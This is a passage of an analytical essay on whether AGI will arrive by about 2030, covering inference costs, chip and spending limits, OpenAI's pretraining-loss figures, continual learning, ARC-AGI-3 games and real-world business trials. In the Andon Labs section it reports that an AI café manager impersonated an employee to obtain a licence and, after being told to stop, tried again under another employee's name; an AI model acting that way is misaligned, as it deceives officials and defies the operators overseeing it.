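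This is only one analysis, based on a set of tidy, mostly software tasks. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the 3% figure too low. Counting failed attempts raised the ratio for some early reasoning models, but the ratio still did not rise over time.

If AI does a task for 3% of what a person costs, a company could spend about 30 times as much before the two cost the same. By Ord's estimate, 30 times as much thinking is worth about ten times as much pretraining, or half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a company can raise spending this much only once before AI becomes more expensive than people, because a second thirtyfold increase would make it cost 30 times as much as a person. Wiblin adds that the gain from so much extra thinking is often small, though he thinks companies might pay for it anyway to replace their most expensive employees,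 such as AI researchers.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of ability also drops quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, a preview version of o3 scored close to 90% at the end of 2024 for about $4,500 a question. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about $11 a question. This 400-fold drop is extreme because OpenAI had o3 attempt each puzzle many times, which made the starting price unusually high.

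*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a reply to Ord, gives a more typical figure. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed five million that December. Since GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the price of that score fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Prices fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips improve. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk at FAR.AI, gives a range of nine- to 900-fold a year for different benchmark levels.

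Benchmarks probably exaggerate the drop in price, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found very fast price declines, but much of the progress it measured on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Both findings are compatible with Redwood Research's steady 3%. A task that costs 3% of a person's pay this year may cost 0.3 to 0.6% next year, but by then the best models will be doing longer tasks, again for about 3%.

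Epoch AI also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the original chart, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. And OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In a smaller experiment by other researchers, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase as an older method did. If the same were true of the largest models, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

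### Why inputs can't keep growing this fast

Even if AI stays cheap to run, better AI may become too expensive to develop. The AI industry has grown so fast partly by taking over chips, memory, electricity and skilled staff that other industries were using. Wiblin calculates that if this continues, AI will use a huge fraction of the world's supply of these resources by sometime between 2030 and 2032. After that, the industry can grow only as fast as the world builds more chip factories and power stations and makes better chips.

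In July 2026 he gave these figures:

- The computing power available for AI triples every year.
- The industry is spending about $600 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026.
- The number of machines that print chips grows by only about 20% a year.
- Over the past decade, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year.

At that rate of decline, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so spending has to slightly more than double annually for computing power to triple. Spending would rise from $600 billion in 2026 to about $2.6 trillion in 2028 and $12 trillion in 2030, the last of these around a tenth of world economic output. It would have to be even higher if prices don't fall, and the rent for older chips has risen this year.

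The supply of chips suggests a similar date. Suppose AI already uses nearly all advanced chips, the number of machines that print them grows by 20% a year, and each chip improves by 40% a year. Computing power would then grow 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. A hundredfold increase, which now takes about four years, would take nine.

Investors could stop paying before either limit applies. Wiblin expects a single model might eventually cost $1 trillion to train, and few people would finance that unless it was already clear that AI could replace human labour on a massive scale. He estimates the data centres built in 2026 will have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of $200 billion a year by December. However, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to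 May, and customers still fully use AI chips that are six to eight years old, so owners have longer to recover the purchase price.

This is why many forecasters expect either AGI by about 2030 or slower progress afterwards. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs between one and 10,000 times today's computing power, and that each of the four tenfold increases in that range is equally likely to produce it. A tenfold increase takes about two years at the present pace and would take about four and a half after the slowdown. The slowdown alone would therefore cut the yearly chance of AGI by more than half. The long tail of the Metaculus forecast fits this pattern.

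Better software could make up for part of the slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold, but different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured a slower rate in small experiments with public methods. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The leading companies may do better with private methods and larger models.

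If software efficiency triples every year, the slowdown in chips would reduce the combined growth from ninefold to fivefold a year, which is still very fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments to improve software, so software progress might slow too.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Ord's pessimism also depended on the claim that pretraining had stalled. He wrote in 2025 that companies had made little progress in scaling it since GPT-4. OpenAI had trained one model, GPT-4.5, with ten times as much computation, and then quietly retired it.

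On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies use this measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, to agree on safety limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of *x* means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−*x*).

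The losses below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

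These small differences in loss compound over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so if computing power grows steadily, the loss should fall more slowly over time.

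OpenAI's figures therefore contradict the claim that pretraining had reached its limit, but also show why people believed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Ord was right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI, though the stall was temporary.

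The seven-fold acceleration may be temporary too. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then used two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. A rough way to allow for this is to average over the whole period. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and autumn 2026, when it reached 0.76. That is twice the slow rate but about a quarter of the fast one. OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 in spring 2027 at the fast rate, but not until 2028 at the average rate.

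Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord suspects this, although Mowshowitz doubts it. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress during the flat stretch. It can't explain the steep drop since February unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so the progress is less likely to be an artifact of OpenAI's test.

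Pretraining loss also leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress continues without better pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. It isn't clear that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, progress would continue at roughly half speed if one of the two kinds of training stalled.

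*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, limits on chips and electricity would matter much less for forecasts of AGI before 2030.

### What is still open

The cost of running AI is no longer a good reason to expect AGI only after 2030. AI remains much cheaper than people on the tasks it can do, and its price keeps falling. The limit on inputs is a better reason, because it depends on how fast the world can build chip factories, and nothing in 2026 changed that speed much.

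The cost of further training is harder to judge. OpenAI plotted its models' losses by date, and Raschka would still like to see them plotted against the computing power used. Without that chart, people outside the company can't tell whether it found cheaper ways to improve its models or simply spent far more. Nor has any leading company published enough about its recent reinforcement learning to test Ord's 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI's next few models should at least show whether the acceleration in pretraining was more than catching up. If the loss is still well above 0.70 in the second half of 2027, the acceleration was probably only catching up.

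## Whether AI can learn new tasks and handle messy work

Besides the cost of scaling, the people who lengthened their AGI forecasts in 2025 worried that AI was not flexible enough to do a whole job. They had three abilities in mind:

- Transfer is the ability to do tasks unlike those in the training data.
- Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience, as a new employee does.
- Competence at messy work means coping with unclear goals, slow feedback and no automatic check of success.

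A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might solve a new kind of puzzle but remember nothing it learned the next day. Since 2025, AI has made enormous progress on tests of transfer but little visible progress in continual learning. It has also got better at messy work, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument about continual learning in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. By then he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These tasks are short, self-contained and involve only text, so they should suit a language model. He rated the models five out of ten and still hired people.

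Patel granted that a model may start out better than an average person at many tasks. But he said his editors had become extremely good by noticing small things themselves and learning what his audience liked. A model doesn't improve this way, so all a user can do is write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes became.

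The problem arises because ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Anything the model picks up during a session exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Patel noticed that models improved within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended. Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries, which helps, but it often undid improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summaries left out the reasons for them.

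Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could automate such work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He expected dramatic effects because copies of a model could pool what they learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

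Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. An AI has to work for hours on such a task before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes training slow. Developers also lack a large stock of recorded computer use to train on, whereas they had plenty of text.

An *AI 2027* author replied beneath the essay that they agreed with most of this but put the chance of continual learning by the end of 2028 at 50%. They expected that AI with strong programming skills would speed up AI research, so an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 could come years earlier.

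In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether human learning is so different from AI learning. He thought people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each example, but both weaknesses were matters of degree and were shrinking. He also thought that AI failed at most useful tasks for simpler reasons, such as confusion, and that it would probably automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people do.

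By December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also noted that AI companies were paying an industry to build practice environments for web browsers, spreadsheets and other software. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel (2025) therefore argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this practice pointless, or AGI is not imminent.

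The dilemma is too strict, because a company can profit from rehearsed skills for several years even if it expects to replace them later. If Greenblatt is right, these skills might also be enough to automate AI research, which could then produce continual learning. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, objects more fundamentally that language models are a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to imitate what people write, has no goal in the outside world, and gets no feedback from predicting text about whether a statement was right. Animals, he said, learn throughout their lives by acting and seeing what happens, with no separate training phase. In host Dwarkesh Patel's summary of this view, scaling cannot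 give language models this ability. It requires a new architecture, which will make today's approach obsolete.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly answers Sutton's objection, because the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded. But it gets this feedback only during training and only on problems the company has chosen.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and both men call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new ones, though Sutton calls this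 "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but it has not yet done so.

### What GPT-5 could not remember

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compared AI with a well-educated adult and found a weakness much like the one Patel described. They took ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on over a century of test results, and made each worth ten points.

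| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding long documents, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding hidden rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
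| Long-term memory storage | Retaining facts, events and procedures from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

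The tests of memory storage are easy for people. In one, the model must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. In another, it must format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests. Both also scored zero out of four on avoiding made-up facts.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A model with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90%, but it would be odd to call it generally intelligent if it could retain nothing new between sessions. Many models make up for this with very long context windows or by searching external records. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total. A follow-up article, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describes visual processing and continual learning as the hardest remaining gaps, but as ones that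 researchers can close.

The 57% is now well out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still had no score for any model after GPT-5. Newer models would probably score above zero on at least one of the tests where GPT-5 scored zero. GPT-5 failed at adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses, and newer models have become extremely good at a harder version of that task.

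### Puzzles and games no model has seen

The best-known tests of whether AI can transfer its skills to new tasks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system gains new skills. In his original puzzles, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several steps or rules, so people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

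The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% with a small model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

These scores may no longer measure transfer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, until the private test puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. The Foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched each number in the grids to its ARC colour, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

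ARC-AGI-3 was the Foundation's response. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. No one tells the player the rules or even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use.

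If the typical person who completes a level takes *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. Under these rules, trying moves at random earns almost nothing.

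| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports an even lower score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Within about half a year, models went from failing almost completely to perfect or nearly perfect scores.

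Astra's two scores, which started an argument, come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to OpenAI's harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep in the standard harness. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long sessions.

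The harness clearly matters, but the objection goes too far. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so OpenAI's harness arguably makes the comparison fairer. The Foundation had warned against a different kind of harness, which contains human advice about the games. An early harness of that kind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness manages memory, which is useful for any long task. Even with the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness. Its table doesn't show which harness produced the November scores.

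With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison somewhat favours people because it leaves out anyone who failed to complete a level. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand to track objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze game, it began with a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of the moving guards.

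Learning this quickly was expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost roughly 20 times as much as a person, whereas AI costs about 3% as much as a person on METR's software tasks.

Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier, saying progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world and Astra was now building them. But he wanted to know how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI either. Its games, unlike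 most of life, follow fixed rules and have definite endings.

Companies may also have trained on games that resemble these. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 95% within about ten weeks, which could mean that general ability crossed some threshold or that all three companies had trained their models for the test. Some smaller models do well on the older puzzles but badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

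ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that the best models can learn something new within a session, but it doesn't test whether they retain it after the session ends, which was the subject of Patel's complaint. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same distinction, crediting Astra with self-learning "for one session".

### Shops, spreadsheets and vending machines

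Unlike games, most jobs have no clear end point, and a manager may not find out for months, if ever, whether a decision was right. In July 2026, Wiblin reviewed the main attempts to test AI on this kind of work. They appear below from least to most realistic.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Measure | Early result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Specific computer tasks from 44 occupations | Graders compare its answer with an experienced professional's | Better than the professional about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders prefer the professional to Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time |
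| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Money at the end | About $1,000 (mid-2025) | About $10,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in fields such as product management | Share of tasks in which it completes everything | About 3% (Claude Fable 5) | The same; the test was new |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money or holding an event | No fixed score | Models lost track of what they were doing | $2,000 for charity; 23 people at an event |
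| Café in Stockholm (Andon Labs) | Run a real café | Bank balance | $18,000 at the start | $2,000 after two months |
| Shop in San Francisco (Andon Labs) | Run a real shop | Bank balance | $94,000 at the opening | $64,000 after about three months |

GDPval shows the fastest progress, and its tasks are the least messy. People with at least 14 years' experience in their fields wrote the tasks, which are clearly specified and cover only parts of a job. People graded the first results, but AI graded the later ones, and a human panel might score the models lower. Still, less than a year earlier the AI graders had rated the human answers above the models', so Wiblin is confident that the models have improved a lot.

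Later GDPval figures are hard to compare with these. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and GPT-5.5 led in April with 1785. These ratings rank models against each other and don't show their success rate against professionals. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The omission matters because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

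In Vending-Bench 2 the AI can choose from a wide range of actions, and the benchmark's makers think a good human player could earn over $60,000. The unusual winning strategy is to talk suppliers into selling their goods for almost nothing and then sell only items with huge margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models do badly mostly because they don't stop to work out how to play. Some newer models also earn less because their developers trained them to be more ethical, so a lower score doesn't always mean a less capable model.

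AA-Briefcase tests whether AI can produce complex documents based on thousands of disorganised files from people who want different things. Fable 5 did many individual parts well but seldom got everything right. That is a strict standard, and there is no figure for how often a person would meet it.

The AI Village gives groups of models real projects, with modest results. Besides the charity money and the event in a San Francisco park, the models sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Earlier models were confused by their own hallucinations and needed people to intervene. The newer ones mostly stay on track but spend too much time planning. The models, tasks and software have all changed during the project, so nobody can draw a trend line from it.

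Andon Labs went furthest and put AI in charge of two real businesses. In Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas and supervises them through the messaging app Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband, applied to the police for permission to seat customers outside, and sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for the seating application, ordered 120 eggs even though the café can't cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

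Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, runs on Claude. It handles daily operations fairly well, though it once ordered too many toilet seats and offered the spares for sale. Its main weakness is that it does almost no strategic planning.

The falling bank balances are weak evidence by themselves, because there were only two businesses, most new cafés fail under human managers too, and much of the shop's money went on San Francisco rent. The individual mistakes are stronger evidence, because few competent managers would make them. Wiblin describes the progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

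All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, and AI can improve a lot in a few months. But when Epoch AI tried six of the newest models on its office tasks in November, all of them still fell short.

### Whether skills spread from checkable tasks

The argument about flexibility now depends mostly on what researchers call spillover, meaning how much training on tasks that a program can check improves a model at tasks that no program can check. If spillover is strong, companies can make AI competent at messy work just by continuing reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If it is weak, AI could become superhuman at programming and still be mediocre at running a shop.

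At the start of 2025, people had good reason to expect that models trained to reason on some tasks would also reason well on others. Developers had earlier trained models to follow instructions, and that skill had spread surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. When reasoning did not spread in the same way, a senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he had moved his AGI forecast later, because such broad improvement had been one plausible route to very rapid progress. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

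The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a possible explanation. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model already contains enough knowledge of it and the system gets exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. Human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way. On that view, AI will automate one field after another, starting where companies can afford to collect the data and build the checks. Progress could still be fast, but it would depend on investment in each field.

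The coding agents of December 2025 then arrived without any visible progress on continual learning. This is strong evidence that AI can do valuable work without learning on the job.

The agents' work is much weaker evidence of spillover, because Anthropic had trained its models specifically to work independently. It shows what direct training can do. The agents also work mostly on software, where tests provide quick feedback. A project with written code and records may need little of the kind of memory that Patel's editors rely on.

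The GDPval results give the optimists more support. The tasks include work that no simple program can check, such as a financial adviser's report, yet models went from losing most comparisons to winning nearly all of them in less than a year. But a company could train directly on such tasks with another model as the grader, and then the gains would not be spillover either. The ARC-AGI-3 results have the opposite limitation, because the games are unfamiliar but each has an exact winning condition.

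Researchers could settle this by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them extra practice on checkable problems, and comparing them on messy work. AI companies may have done something similar, but if so, they haven't published it, and Wiblin says outsiders remain "incredibly in the dark" about the size of the effect.

It is also unclear whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing, because the two kinds of test have no common unit. On Vending-Bench 2, the final balance rose tenfold in about a year, which looks slightly faster than the eightfold growth in time horizons that a four-month doubling time implies. But profit, which excludes the $500 the AI starts with, rose 19-fold, while the shortfall from a good human player's $60,000 shrank by only 15%, from $59,000 to $50,000. All three calculations are correct, but they don't show whether AI's performance at running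 vending machines is catching up with its performance on software tasks.

A better test would give models the same job in two versions, one with a clear specification and an automatic check, and the other as a client might bring it, with missing information and conflicting requests. Testers could time skilled people on both and calculate each model's time horizon for each version. If the ratio of the first horizon to the second fell from one generation of models to the next, the gap between well-specified and messy work would be closing.

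Until someone builds such a test, businesses like Andon Labs' may be the best indicator. Wiblin says that if the shops became profitable and competed successfully with human managers, he would see that as a major sign that full AGI was close.

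## Whether AI can make original scientific discoveries

Scientific research is also messy work, and in 2025 many people who expected AGI to arrive late thought research required an originality that AI lacked. During 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether this answers their doubt depends on what kind of originality they meant.

### The argument from creativity

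In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that one ability AI still lacked was inventing scientific hypotheses. His test was whether a system that knew only what Einstein knew could arrive at relativity. Einstein had to find the problem himself by noticing that two successful theories conflicted, then give up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, so a system that failed this test would not qualify, however well it did everything else.

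In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had always been a top student, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions, but he couldn't invent anything useful that wasn't already in a book. He thought language models had the same weakness, and that benchmarks such as FrontierMath didn't reveal it because they too are exams with known answers.

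Wolf believes breakthroughs come from people who doubt what they have learned. Copernicus did so when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, which biologists knew as a bacterial immune system, to edit genes. Wolf expected current methods to produce only "a country of yes-men on servers". He was still making this argument in June, according to *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025).

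Wolf also wrote in advance that an elegant proof would not change his mind. He was fairly sure that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He compared this to move 37, with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised professional Go players in 2016. The move was brilliant, but AlphaGo found it within the existing rules of Go, whereas an Einstein would have invented the game. The equivalent of inventing a game in mathematics would be to connect unrelated fields and propose a fruitful new area of research.

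Discussions of creativity often run together three abilities:

- Solving a posed problem means answering a question that someone else has stated exactly.
- Finding a new method means inventing a technique or construction that specialists did not have.
- Posing a new question or theory means seeing that something is worth asking, or that an accepted picture is wrong, when nobody has set the task.

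Hassabis and Wolf cared most about new questions and theories. Forecasters need events they can score, so they asked about famous open problems instead.

### What forecasters expected in mathematics

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. In 2025, LEAP's experts answered a related question about the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. The panel was widely split, with the most optimistic quarter giving at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter giving 30% or less.

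Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He underestimated progress on FrontierMath and expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, a milder form of Wolf's argument.

Specialists also misjudged their own subjects. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in January 2026 he thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve. It was resolved in October. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that no AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough, though some were as good as papers in professional journals. The first historically significant AI result came five weeks later.

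### From one conjecture to hundreds of results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can grow only barely faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements in which it grows like *n*^(1+*δ*), for some fixed *δ* above zero. The model did this during routine evaluation, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

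Scott Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes how the model's counterexample directly inspired people to find a counterexample to another conjecture, almost entirely by themselves. Days later, a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

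The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents did the work under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI had started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents took about 88 hours and the Lean version took 17 more.

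Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after news of their work reached the company. According to Willison, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had not looked up user data, but he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained on his Codex sessions.

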